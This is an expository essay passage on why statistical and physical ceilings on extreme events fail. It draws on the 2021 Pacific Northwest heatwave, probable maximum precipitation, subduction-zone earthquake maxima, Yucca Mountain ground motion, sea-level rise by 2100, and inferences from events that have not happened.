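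Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl (2011) reached this conclusion for earthquakes in *Estimation of the Maximum Possible Magnitude in the Framework of a Doubly Truncated Gutenberg–Richter Model*. They assumed that magnitudes follow an exponential curve up to a maximum, which is equivalent to a truncated power law for energy. Unless the seismologist assumes an upper bound for that maximum in advance, its confidence interval can be infinite at any level of confidence. Assuming a bound makes the interval finite, but its width depends heavily on the bound. They recommend instead estimating the largest magnitude expected within a stated period, which the data can support.

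Data can refute a ceiling much more easily than they can establish one, because a single reliable observation above H refutes it. Earthquakes have exceeded several official maxima, and in 2021 temperatures exceeded a ceiling that statisticians had fitted to decades of records.

### The heatwave of June 2021

In late June 2021 a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada broke temperature records by several degrees. Temperature doesn't have a fat tail. Its fitted ξ is usually negative, which under the standard theory means it has a finite endpoint, and records often lie close to that endpoint. Ceiling estimates should therefore work far better for temperature than for epidemic deaths.

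*Attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip et al., 2022) fitted a GEV distribution to the temperature of the hottest day of each year up to 2020, averaged over a region around Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. The fitted distribution, which shifts upward with global warming, described the earlier data very well and had an upper bound of 35.5°C, give or take 1.3°C. The previous record was 34.0°C. In 2021 the temperature reached 39.7°C, exceeding the bound by more than three times the stated margin.

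Philip et al. tried two other fits. The first still excluded the 2021 value but allowed only curves whose upper bound lay above it. ξ moved from about −0.4 to about −0.2, the fit to earlier years became noticeably worse, and the heatwave still had an estimated return period of more than 10,000 years. The second included 2021 as an ordinary data point and gave a return period of about 1,000 years, with a lower limit of 100. Philip et al. found none of the three approaches fully satisfactory but used the last.

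The right choice depends on whether 2021 was extremely bad luck or whether some feedback amplified the heat beyond what could be inferred from earlier years. Philip et al. assumed bad luck and left the alternative open. Work by Bercos-Hickey and colleagues gives the alternative some support. When they added the 2021 temperatures, the GEV curve no longer fitted the data adequately at many weather stations (summarised in Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023, *Explaining the unexplainable*).

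Later researchers have mostly blamed how statisticians made the fits. Zeder, Sippel and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of a short observational record*, tested the standard method on climate simulations and artificial data. They found that short records generally lead it to underestimate the temperatures of rare heatwaves and overestimate how rare a given heatwave is. This bias has grown in recent decades as the warming trend has strengthened. Researchers also tend to analyse a region just after an extreme event there, which creates a selection effect, and the result depends on whether they include that event.

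Patel and Schneider used almost 13,000 years of simulated weather on an ocean-covered planet to test how record length affects estimates of ξ. Records shorter than 30 years generally gave estimates that were too low, and combining many short records did not remove the bias. They put the minimum at 30 to 50 years for most purposes. The Pacific Northwest record was about 70 years long, so its length alone probably doesn't explain the failure. However, they simulated a stable climate, without the warming that occurred in the real one.

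Zhang and colleagues attribute the earlier models' failure to treating each station separately. A heatwave affects many stations at once, so a temperature that one station narrowly missed may appear in its neighbours' records. The team fitted a joint model to data from 438 US stations from 1950 to 2020, allowing for greenhouse gases, drought and other influences. More than 96% of the 2021 temperatures fell below the model's central estimates of the upper bounds. This is a large improvement, but the model still set the bound too low at some stations, and the team built it knowing which event the earlier models had missed.

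According to *Extremes on Rewind* (2026), this heatwave had similar physical causes to past ones, but several were exceptionally strong. Zhang and colleagues emphasise a more unusual contribution from a band of moist air that crossed the Pacific a few days earlier and released heat as its water condensed. They also report that weather services accurately predicted the temperatures several days ahead. Physical models of the atmosphere could therefore produce an event that the statistical ceiling had ruled out.

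The 1.3°C margin covered only the uncertainty from having a limited number of years of data. It left out the chance that a GEV curve with a constant shape was the wrong model, or that 2021 would not follow it. With a fat tail, the same omission could also badly distort the average.

### Why past forecasts cannot settle the matter

Another approach is to compare the track records of forecasters who use different ceilings. Statisticians grade probability forecasts with scoring rules, in which a lower score is better. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. Proper rules can treat ceilings very differently.

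The logarithmic score is −ln f(y), where f(y) is the probability density the forecast gave the outcome y. If y is above the ceiling, the density is zero and the score is infinitely bad, so no later success can make up for it. Until that happens, the ceiling slightly improves the score, because truncation raises the density everywhere below it. In the Pareto example, a ceiling at 10,000 improves the score by 0.01 per forecast, and a ceiling at 100 million improves it by 0.0001.

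The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the distance between the forecast's cumulative probability F and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is always finite for a truncated forecast. For the unbounded Pareto with α = 0.5, it is infinite whatever the outcome, because the integral of 1/x diverges. In this example, the CRPS therefore can't compare a forecast with a ceiling to one without, but it can compare two ceilings.

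| Outcome | Log score, ceiling 10,000 | Log score, ceiling 1 million | CRPS, ceiling 10,000 | CRPS, ceiling 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.76 | 2.77 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| 20,000 | Infinite | 15.5 | 19,807 | 19,488 |

An outcome of 20,000 is impossible under a forecast with a ceiling of 10,000, yet if it occurs, that forecast's CRPS is only 1.6% worse than that of a forecast with a ceiling of one million. If the true ceiling is one million, the forecast with the lower ceiling still gets the better CRPS about 94% of the time. The correct forecast's average CRPS is only 0.3% better (988 versus 991, where lower is better), although its predicted mean is ten times higher.

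Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that every proper scoring rule has this kind of blind spot, subject to mild technical conditions. They mix a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true distribution G. However small λ is, the mixture has the heavier tail. But its average score is worse than that of G by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number, so the difference shrinks to zero as λ does.

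Allowing one chance in a thousand of a value around a million, as in the earlier example, multiplies the predicted mean by about eleven. If the ceiling at 10,000 is correct, this allowance worsens the logarithmic score by only 0.001 per forecast, a difference too small to detect in any realistic track record.

Brehmer and Strokorb also consider asking forecasters for the ceiling directly and scoring their answers. They prove that no scoring function can make the true ceiling the uniquely best answer. Mixing any amount of a distribution with a higher ceiling into another raises the ceiling all the way to the higher value, while average scores change gradually with the amount mixed in.

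*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that combining several scoring rules doesn't help to detect what each of them misses. If a collection of rules could always separate the true distribution from every distribution with a heavier tail, its penalties for forecasts with too light a tail would have no upper limit. Such a collection could distinguish right tails from wrong ones but could not rank imperfect forecasts, which is the purpose of scoring them.

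The problem also appears in practice. Allen and colleagues compared 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts with measurements at 112 stations in central Europe. They corrected the raw forecasts in two ways, one of which assumed a thinner tail. The thinner-tailed version had a CRPS about 1% better, but it was badly unreliable for heavy rain.

They propose checking the tail separately, which they call tail calibration. The analyst chooses a high threshold, then compares how often outcomes exceeded it with the forecast frequency, and the sizes of the excesses with the predicted sizes. The version with the heavier tail did much better on this check. But the highest threshold was 15 mm of rain, which about one measurement in 200 exceeds, so there were hundreds of cases to count. Nobody can make the same check at a ceiling that no outcome has approached.

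## Ceilings derived from physics

A forecaster who can't find a ceiling in the data can try to derive one from physics. The derivation is meant to establish premise 2 of the no-mechanism argument, that no known mechanism can reach H. Earth scientists and engineers have derived ceilings for rainfall, earthquake magnitude, ground shaking and sea-level rise. All four derivations combine accounting limits with process limits, and the process limits have caused most of the problems.

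### Probable maximum precipitation

For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed dams and nuclear plants to withstand the "probable maximum precipitation" (PMP), officially defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given duration, storm area, place and season. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) counts more than 16,000 high-hazard dams and 50 nuclear power plants in the United States. The idea of designing for the largest possible flood took hold after the flood of March 1913, which killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana and other states. Robert Horton, the leading hydrologist of the time, thought it "not difficult to show" that rain has a natural limit. He worked on the problem until his death in 1945 but never produced a complete theory.

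An upper limit on rainfall is easy to calculate from the amount of water in the atmosphere, but it is far too high to help an engineer. The atmosphere holds roughly 13,000 cubic kilometres of water at any moment, enough to cover 13,000 square kilometres to a depth of one kilometre. Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, dropped about 0.8 metres of rain on an area of that size in three days.

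A useful ceiling therefore needs a model of how quickly a storm can gather moisture and turn it into rain. Meteorologists write the rainfall P as

P = E × w × q × D

where q is the moisture in the rising air, w is the speed at which the air rises, E is the share of the moisture that falls as rain, and D is the duration. When the US Weather Bureau developed its method in the 1940s, it had long records of humidity but no measurements of w. It got around this by inferring w and E from the rainfall itself:

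1. Collect the most extreme storms on record, and assume that at least one of them had nearly the largest possible value of E × w.
2. Estimate the moisture q in each storm, usually from the dew point of the air flowing into it.
3. Find the highest moisture that the same place could have at that time of year.
4. Multiply the observed rainfall by the ratio of the highest moisture to the observed moisture. This is moisture maximisation.
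5. Move each storm to other places where it could plausibly have occurred, adjusting for humidity and terrain. This is storm transposition.
6. Draw a smooth curve over the largest results.

Suppose a storm dropped 300 mm of rain from air containing 50 mm of water, and the air there could contain at most 65 mm. Moisture maximisation multiplies the rainfall by 65/50, or 1.3, giving 390 mm.

The moisture figure in step 3 is often the value expected once in 100 years, so it is not a true accounting limit in those cases. Analysts also cap the ratio in step 4 at 1.5, a number for which the National Academies committee found no clear justification. Step 4 assumes that moister air would not make the storm more vigorous. Recent research contradicts this for short storms, in which hourly rainfall extremes increase by 1.5 to 2 times as much as the moisture does. In the example, 30% more moisture would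 then bring 45% to 60% more rain, for a total of up to 480 mm.

The biggest weakness is in step 1. Nobody derived a maximum for E × w from physics, so the method takes it from the most violent storms that someone happened to measure. Like any ceiling based on the largest value in a sample, the estimate can be too low, although the moisture adjustment raises it somewhat.

Estimates of the maximum physically possible rainfall apply recorded storms to other places where they could have occurred. This step, called transposition, excludes places where meteorologists see no mechanism for such a storm, so a changed judgement about one storm can lower the maximum across a whole state. In July 1942, a storm near Smethport, Pennsylvania, dropped 780 mm of rain in 4.5 hours, according to a measurement from a mason jar. Federal meteorologists decided that a similar storm could occur anywhere in a region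 stretching about 1,000 miles from Alabama to New York, but not beyond the Appalachians, because such storms could not cross the mountains. The National Academies committee called this plausible but found no compelling scientific argument for it. Several eastern states have since commissioned their own studies, with results 20% to 60% below the federal values. The committee attributes the reduction largely to tighter limits on where a few crucial storms, especially Smethport, could have occurred.

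### Hershfield's method and its critics

The hydrologist D. M. Hershfield proposed a simpler, statistical version in 1961. Hershfield took 2,645 rain-gauge records containing about 95,000 station-years of data, and calculated how far the wettest day in each record lay above the average of that station's yearly maxima. The largest gap was 15 standard deviations, so the formula became

PMP = mean of the yearly maxima + 15 × their standard deviation

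Hershfield later replaced the 15 with a value between 5 and 20 that depends on the duration and the local climate. The World Meteorological Organization adopted this version as a standard method.

Koutsoyiannis (1999), in *A probabilistic view of Hershfield's method for estimating probable maximum precipitation*, reanalysed the same data. The most extreme records spread further apart as they increase, whereas a ceiling near 15 standard deviations should make them bunch up. A GEV distribution with a ξ of 0.13, which has no upper bound, fits the data well. Under that distribution, rainfall of 15 standard deviations is expected about once in 60,000 years, so Hershfield's factor is about the largest value one would expect in 95,000 station-years. A larger collection would probably have produced a higher one. The World Meteorological Organization's manual mentions factors of 25 to 30 in the United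 States and Canada.

A ξ of 0.13 means a tail exponent of nearly 8, so a distant ceiling has almost no effect on average rainfall. The ceiling matters to dam engineers because they need a value far out in the tail, and because calling that value a maximum implies that the dam has no risk.

Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis (2006), in *A probabilistic approach to the concept of Probable Maximum Precipitation*, tested moisture maximisation on records from Athens and four Dutch stations. They found no sign of an upper bound in either the dew points or the rainfall. For Athens the method gave a maximum of 240 mm in a day, but deleting a single data point would have lowered it to about 190 mm. They estimated the chance of exceeding 240 mm at 0.27% a year, or about once in 370 years. Hershfield's method, another standard way to estimate the most rain that could physically fall in a day, gives 424 mm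 for the same observatory, almost twice as much.

The critics' return periods are also uncertain, because they come from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data. The National Academies report cites Whittier Narrows Dam in California, where the estimated yearly chance of exceeding the PMP has a mean of about 1 in 21,000 and an uncertainty range of nearly three orders of magnitude. An estimate with that range is still more useful to an engineer than a probability of zero, because it shows how wrong the estimate could be.

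### Storms that exceeded the maximum

NOAA's *Comparison of Generalized Estimates of Probable Maximum Precipitation With Greatest Observed Rainfalls* (1980) reports that, of about 675 major storms in the eastern United States, 177 reached at least half the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) for some area and duration, and about 1% came within 20% of it. The Smethport storm came closest, averaging 97% of the six-hour PMP over ten square miles. But it was also one of the storms that meteorologists had used to set the PMP, so the fact that it stayed below the ceiling is poor evidence for the ceiling.

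Harvey provided an independent test of the PMP. *Hurricane Harvey highlights* reports that the storm dropped 805 mm of rain in 72 hours over 5,000 square miles near Houston, where the PMP was 780 mm, and 686 mm over 10,000 square miles, where the PMP was 673 mm. These excesses are only 2% to 3%, so the PMP would still have served engineers well as a very high design value. However, the National Academies report cites an estimate that Harvey would have produced far more rain at its wettest locations if it had followed the slower track in earlier forecasts.

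World rainfall records have also exceeded a supposed limit. A 1994 National Research Council report included a curve that appeared to show the most rain that could fall at any point on Earth over a given period, about 3,250 mm for three days. In February 2007, rainfall from a storm on La Réunion, a mountainous island in the Indian Ocean, exceeded the curve by 500 mm to more than 1,000 mm over periods of three to six days.

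Hydrologists had long since stopped treating estimates of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) as strict maxima in practice, although the definition still described a physical maximum. Salas, Anderson and Papalexiou report in *PMP and Climate Variability and Change* that hydrologists abandoned the original name, "maximum possible precipitation", as records of extreme storms accumulated. Australian guidelines have assigned the PMP a probability of being exceeded since 1987.

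The National Academies committee recommended in 2024 that the United States also stop defining probable maximum precipitation (PMP) as an upper bound. Its new definition of PMP is the depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate. The committee found no physical theory that establishes a bound and no statistical evidence for one, and said the data suggest unbounded, heavy-tailed distributions. Some bound must exist because the planet's water is finite, but it seems to be too high to affect the data.

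The new definition requires someone to choose the probability. Current PMP values have, very roughly, between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of being exceeded each year. If every high-hazard dam in the country had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing catastrophically each year, about two would fail annually, which the committee thought the public would probably not accept. The committee wants government agencies to set the probability and computer models of the atmosphere to be used to estimate the rainfall. The first updated estimates may arrive as soon as June 2030 if the work is fully funded, according to *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimates* by the engineering consultancy GZA.

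### Maximum earthquake magnitude

The largest earthquakes happen in subduction zones, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. Ruff and Kanamori (1980), in *Seismicity and the subduction process*, proposed that the size of the largest earthquake in each zone depends on two properties of the sinking plate. A young plate is warm and buoyant, so it presses against the plate above, and fast convergence increases the pressure. Old plates are dense and sink more easily. Ruff and Kanamori fitted an equation to the largest known earthquakes:

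magnitude = 8.01 − 0.00953 × T + 0.143 × V

T is the plate's age in millions of years and V is its convergence speed in centimetres a year. A 20-million-year-old plate converging at 11 cm a year, roughly as in southern Chile, gives a magnitude of 9.4. The 1960 earthquake there was a 9.5. A 130-million-year-old plate converging at 9 cm a year, roughly as off north-east Japan, gives 8.1.

The equation describes a correlation, and using it as a ceiling requires assuming that each zone had already had an earthquake close to its maximum. The recent record off Japan seemed to support a low ceiling. EARTH Magazine's *Superquakes, Supercycles and Global Earthquake Clustering* lists earthquakes of magnitude 8.4, 7.1 and 7.6 near Sendai in 1933, 1936 and 1978.

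The Sumatra earthquake of 2004 reached about magnitude 9.1, and the Tohoku earthquake off Japan in 2011 reached about 9.0. Seismologists had thought neither region capable of much more than 8.4, according to *Superquakes and Supercycles* (Goldfinger, Ikeda and colleagues, 2013). An earthquake of magnitude 9.0 releases about eight times as much energy as one of 8.4. The sinking plate was old in both places, which was expected to make such earthquakes less likely. Wirth, Sahakian and colleagues conclude in *The occurrence and hazards of great subduction zone earthquakes* that the two earthquakes dispelled the hypothesis that plate age and convergence rate control where great earthquakes can occur.

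The original pattern may have been largely an accident of timing, a possibility Swafford, Stein and Okal raised after the Sumatra earthquake in *Is Much of Where Giant Trench Earthquakes Occur Simply a Sampling Bias?* (2006). Plates that converge quickly build up strain quickly, so they produce giant earthquakes more often, and a short record is more likely to include one. A slow zone may be capable of an equally large earthquake that hasn't happened since seismometers came into use.

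McCaffrey (2008) made a similar argument in *Global frequency of magnitude 9 earthquakes*, three years before Tohoku. Giant earthquakes in any one subduction zone are at least hundreds of years apart, so the modern record is too short to rule out a magnitude 9 in any of these zones. McCaffrey estimated that the world should have one to three magnitude 9 earthquakes per century.

Kagan and Jackson (2013), in *Tohoku Earthquake: A Surprise?*, put the interval between magnitude 9 earthquakes in the Tohoku area at about 350 years. If they occur at random, a century of records has a 75% chance of containing none. Kagan and Jackson also concluded that the historical record is too short to give a reliable maximum for subduction zones, so they estimated one from the movement of the plates. The calculation works roughly as follows:

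1. Measure how fast the plates converge, and multiply by the area of the fault and the stiffness of the rock. This gives the total seismic moment, a measure of earthquake size, that slip on the fault must release each year on average.
2. Subtract the share that the fault releases by creeping without earthquakes.
3. Count the moderate earthquakes and assume that larger ones follow a power law up to some limit H.
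4. Find the H at which the earthquakes add up to the required total.

Plate motion sets something close to an accounting limit on earthquakes, because over the long run they can't release more slip than it supplies. But this limits only the total, and deriving a limit on a single earthquake from it requires a process model. Seismic moment has a tail exponent of about 2/3, and with that exponent the mean of a truncated Pareto distribution is roughly proportional to the cube root of H, the largest possible moment. H is therefore roughly proportional to the cube of the estimated total. If the true total is twice the estimate, H is about eight times the value first calculated, which adds 0.6 to the maximum magnitude.

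The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so even this large uncertainty leaves a usable answer. Kagan and Jackson obtained maxima of about 9.0 to 9.7 for all subduction zones, and could not statistically distinguish the major zones from one another. They published after Tohoku, so they did not predict that earthquake, but their method relies much less on whether a particular zone has already had its largest earthquake. Schäfer and Wenzel (2019), in *Global Megathrust Earthquake Hazard*, describe partly contradictory opinions among seismologists about how to estimate the maximum. Some infer it from past earthquakes, and others from the physical characteristics of the zone.

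### Ground shaking at Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain in Nevada was the planned site of an underground repository for American nuclear waste. Regulations required the repository's designers to consider events with a yearly probability as low as one in 100 million. Experts completed a study of the site's earthquake hazard in 1998, and engineers later extended its results to that probability.

Hazard studies predict the typical shaking from an earthquake's magnitude and distance, then allow for scatter around the prediction. They usually assume that the logarithm of the shaking follows a normal distribution:

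shaking = median × e^(σz)

where z is a draw from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the amount of scatter. This tail is thinner than a power law, but it has no upper limit. Suppose a nearby fault has one large earthquake every 10,000 years and σ is 0.6. To reach a yearly probability of one in 100 million, the engineer needs the level of shaking that only one in 10,000 such earthquakes would exceed. That is 3.7 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, or about nine times the median.

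At the lowest probabilities, the Yucca Mountain study implied ground accelerations above ten times gravity and ground velocities above 10 metres per second. Seismologists did not find these figures credible because they were several times larger than any on record.

Bommer, Abrahamson and colleagues (2004) warned in *The Challenge of Defining Upper Bounds on Earthquake Ground Motions* against the easy remedy of cutting off the scatter in ground-motion predictions at two or three standard deviations. Real recordings reach about three standard deviations, and there was no physical basis for choosing any particular cut-off. A defensible limit would have to come from how much shaking a fault can produce and the ground can transmit.

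Rock strength supplies such a limit. A shear wave, which shakes the ground from side to side, puts the rock under a stress equal to its density times the wave speed times the velocity of the ground. If the stress exceeds the strength of the rock, the rock yields and can't pass on the full motion. In the simplest case,

maximum ground velocity = strength / (density × wave speed)

For rock with a strength of 10 million pascals, a density of 2,000 kg per cubic metre and a wave speed of 2,000 metres per second, the maximum is 2.5 metres per second.

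Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007) carried out a much fuller calculation in *Physical Limits on Ground Motion at Yucca Mountain*. They limited the stress available to drive an earthquake to what the Earth's crust could hold, and simulated ruptures that released it. For the worst case, they chose rupture speeds that made waves from all parts of the fault reach the repository together. The largest horizontal ground velocity in their simulations was 3.6 metres per second. The hazard study's average estimate exceeded this at yearly probabilities below about one in a million, so that part of its curve described shaking stronger than the rock could produce.

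The calculated limit on vertical velocity was 5.7 metres per second, higher than the hazard study's estimate even at a probability of one in 100 million, so the calculation did not show that all the earlier estimates were too high. Strong shaking would have toppled the precariously balanced rocks near the mountain, so their survival is separate evidence against the most extreme horizontal values.

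This ceiling is the best of the four because it depends least on premise 3. An undiscovered fault or an unusual kind of rupture would still have to break rock of limited strength and send its waves through the rock around the repository. Engineers can also test the strength of rock without waiting for a record-breaking earthquake. The calculation does rely on process models, however. Andrews and colleagues simulated ruptures in two dimensions and had to estimate how a whole mountain behaves from what they knew about its rock.

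The limit also applies only to velocity at one site. Stress constrains acceleration much less directly, because rapid vibration can produce high acceleration at a modest velocity. In 2008 an earthquake in Iwate and Miyagi, Japan, produced a vertical acceleration of nearly four times gravity. Aoi, Kunugi and Fujiwara (2008), in *Trampoline Effect in Extreme Ground Motion*, explained it with a new model in which loose surface layers bounce like a body on a trampoline. A cap on vertical acceleration based only on the mechanisms known in 2007 might have been too low.

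### Sea-level rise by 2100

If all the ice on land melted, the sea would rise by about 65 metres. This limit depends only on how much ice there is, so a useful ceiling for 2100 has to limit how fast the ice could reach the ocean.

*Kinematic Constraints on Glacier Contributions to 21st-Century Sea-Level Rise* (Pfeffer, Harper and O'Neel, 2008) derives a ceiling on sea-level rise from how fast glaciers would have to move to produce it. Much of Greenland's ice reaches the sea through gaps in the bedrock, and the volume passing through a gap each year is the gap's cross-section times the glacier's speed. For Greenland alone to raise the sea by 2 metres by 2100, its outlet glaciers would have to average at least 27 km a year, starting immediately. The fastest speed then on record was below 15 km a year, and it was measured only for a short time near the end of one glacier.

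The cross-sections come from measurements of the bedrock, and multiplying them by speed is simple arithmetic, but Pfeffer and colleagues had to judge the maximum speed, which they did mostly from observed glaciers. They then built an extreme scenario for every source of sea-level rise, with Greenland's outlet glaciers speeding up roughly tenfold.

| Source | Extreme scenario for 2100 |
|---|---|
| Greenland | 0.54 m |
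| Antarctica | 0.62 m |
| Other glaciers and ice caps | 0.55 m |
| Expansion of warming seawater | 0.30 m |
| Total | 2.0 m |

"Kinematic Constraints on Glacier Contributions to 21st-Century Sea-Level Rise" (2008) describes a rise of more than 2 metres by 2100 as "physically untenable" and treats 0.8 metres as more plausible. For Greenland alone to add 2 metres, its outlet glaciers would have to average about 27 km a year. Greenland's Jakobshavn glacier set a new speed record in the summer of 2012, when it moved at more than 17 km a year, but that is still far too slow to undermine the paper's argument about Greenland.

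*Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise* (DeConto and Pollard, 2016) posed a more serious challenge to the ceiling by adding two processes to a model of the Antarctic ice sheet. In the first, meltwater splits the floating ice shelves that hold back the glaciers, leaving tall ice cliffs at the water's edge. In the second, a cliff that stands more than about 90 metres above the water collapses under its own weight and exposes another behind it. The edge of the ice sheet can then retreat much faster than the ice flows, so a limit on glacier speed no longer limits the loss. With high emissions, Antarctica added more than a metre to sea level by 2100 in the model. Replacing the 0.62 metres in the table with one metre raises the total to 2.4 metres.

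Later work has weakened the case for rapid cliff collapse. *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice-cliff instability* (Edwards and colleagues, 2019) found that the model could reproduce past changes in sea level without cliff collapse. *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability during the 21st century* (Morlighem and colleagues, 2024) simulated the sudden loss of the ice shelf in front of Thwaites Glacier, widely considered one of Antarctica's most vulnerable glaciers. The cliffs did not undergo runaway collapse in any of the study's three models.

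However, glaciers can retreat quickly in other ways. *Record grounded glacier retreat caused by an ice plain calving process* (Ochwat et al., 2025) reports that Hektoria Glacier on the Antarctic Peninsula lost about 8 km of its length in two months in late 2022. Ochwat and colleagues think the ice was resting on flat seabed and broke away when thinning allowed it to float. Some glaciologists think it was already afloat, which would make the retreat less remarkable. Hektoria is small, and nobody has shown that this could happen across a large part of the ice sheet.

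In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range for sea-level rise of roughly 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100 under very high emissions. It could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists understand some ice-sheet processes poorly. A rise above 2 metres still looks very unlikely, but calling it "physically untenable" was too strong, because that claim depended on having considered every way an ice sheet can lose ice.

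A limit on how fast something can change also rules out more outcomes as the deadline approaches. The sea has risen by about 7 cm since 2008, so reaching 2 metres by 2100 would now require an average of about 26 mm a year, and the current rate is a little over 4 mm. With each year that passes without a large acceleration, even someone who rejects the original speed limit has less reason to worry about 2 metres by 2100.

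### Accounting and process limits in practice

None of the accounting limits failed, but none was tight enough to use without a process model.

| Quantity | Accounting limit | Ceiling after adding a process model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in 72 hours over 5,000 square miles near Houston | About 1 km, from all the water in the atmosphere | 780 mm | Harvey dropped 805 mm |
| Earthquake magnitude off north-east Japan | Long-run total slip only | About 8.4 from plate properties and past earthquakes | Magnitude 9.0 in 2011 |
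| Horizontal ground velocity at Yucca Mountain | Stress that the crust can store | 3.6 metres per second | No earthquake has tested it |
| Sea-level rise by 2100 | About 65 m, from all the ice on land | 2 m | Very unlikely to be exceeded, but no longer considered impossible |

The process model lowered the ceiling by a factor of more than 1,000 for rain and about 30 for sea level. Almost all the practical value of these ceilings therefore came from the process model, which is the less reliable part of the argument. A forecaster who calls such a ceiling "physical" may give it the credibility of the accounting limit, even though the number comes from the process model.

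The process models also took their limiting values from different sources. The rainfall method took the strength of the most efficient storm from past storms, and the earthquake equation took its maxima from past earthquakes. Both ceilings therefore had the weakness of any estimate based on a short record, despite their physical explanations. Pfeffer and colleagues measured the gaps in the bedrock but relied on past observations for the speed of the ice. At Yucca Mountain the limiting value was the strength of rock, which does not depend on how many large earthquakes anyone has recorded.

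Before accepting a process limit, a forecaster can also ask whether the outcome could happen without the step that sets the limit. If it could, the ceiling applies only to the mechanism in the model. All earthquake waves reach the repository through the surrounding rock, but ice can leave a glacier by breaking off as well as by flowing faster.

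## Ceilings inferred from what has not happened

Unlike a process limit, a long record in which an event never happened is evidence against unknown mechanisms that could cause it, as well as known ones. A simple formula turns such a record into a limit on how often the event happens.

### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and falls to 5% when np is about 3. If p were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no events would be below 5%, so statisticians take 3/n as the 95% upper limit on p, which is called the rule of three. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a death can put the upper limit on the risk of death per operation at 1%.

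If we count each of the roughly 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* as a trial, the upper limit on the annual probability of extinction is 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000. This is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and much lower rates fit it better.

The rule limits how often draws exceed a given size, but not how far they exceed it. A hundred draws from the Pareto distribution of the worked examples have a 37% chance of all falling below 10,000. If they do, the rule limits the chance of exceeding 10,000 to 3% (the true figure is 1%), but the next draw above 10,000 could still be a million or a trillion. Outcomes of about a million add less than 100 to the average only if their probability is below 1 in 10,000, and showing that takes 30,000 draws without one. For outcomes of about a billion, it takes 30 million draws.

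This is no obstacle for extinction, which has only one size. But the inference also needs three conditions, whatever the event:

- The process that could cause the event still operates, and no more often than it did during the record.
- The event would have left a trace that lasted until someone looked for it.
- Someone could have been there to see the trace.

### The natural extinction rate

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied this reasoning to natural extinction at two other levels of confidence. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Their looser standard sets the limit at the yearly risk that would have given humanity a 10% chance of surviving this long, and their stricter standard sets it at the risk that would have given a one-in-a-million chance. The table includes the rule of three for comparison.

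| Length of record | Limit at a 10% chance of survival | Rule of three (5%) | Limit at a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (older fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

If the risk varied over time, the same calculation limits its average over the whole period. The longer records give tighter limits but rely more on the assumption that early humans faced much the same hazards as people do now. Modern humans are more numerous and widespread, which probably makes them harder to wipe out. In that case, the limits would still be valid but higher than necessary.

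Estimates based on other species are similar. The highest of several estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. Fossils of humans and their close extinct relatives suggest that a typical species lasted 620,000 years or more. These limits apply to extinctions, so disasters that humans survive can be more frequent. By one estimate, eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material occur about once every 17,000 years, and humans survived the most severe eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

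### Balanced rocks

Balanced rocks like those near Yucca Mountain also stand in parts of California. *Precariously balanced rocks and ground-motion maps for Southern California* (Brune, 1996) treats groups of them as crude instruments that have recorded earthquakes for thousands of years. Brune documented more than 50 of these rocks near Victorville, 30 km from the San Andreas fault.

Rood, Rood and colleagues (2020), in *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks*, turned the idea into a numerical test. They worked at Double Rock, on the coast near the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant:

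1. They measured seven balanced rocks and calculated the chance that shaking of a given strength would topple each one.
2. They dated the rock surfaces that came into the open when neighbouring blocks fell away. Cosmic rays slowly produce the isotope beryllium-10 in exposed rock, so its concentration shows how long a surface has been uncovered. The rocks have had their present shapes for about 21,000 years.
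3. The official hazard model for the area combines many alternative assumptions about faults and shaking. For each combination, they calculated the chance that the most fragile rock would still be standing.
4. They discarded every combination that gave the rock less than a 5% chance and reweighted the rest.

The cut-off in step 4 is another form of the rule of three. It rejects any model in which the rock would topple more often than about once every 7,000 years.

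The balanced rock's survival lowered the mean estimate of the shaking expected once in 10,000 years by 27%, from 1.02 to 0.74 times the acceleration of gravity, and narrowed the uncertainty range by 49%. Engineers design for shaking at these levels, whereas Rood and colleagues consider rock-strength limits like those at Yucca Mountain too high to help with most structures. But the rock's survival doesn't rule out stronger, rarer shaking. If an extreme earthquake strikes the site once in 100,000 years on average, there is an 81% chance that none has struck since the rock took its present shape.

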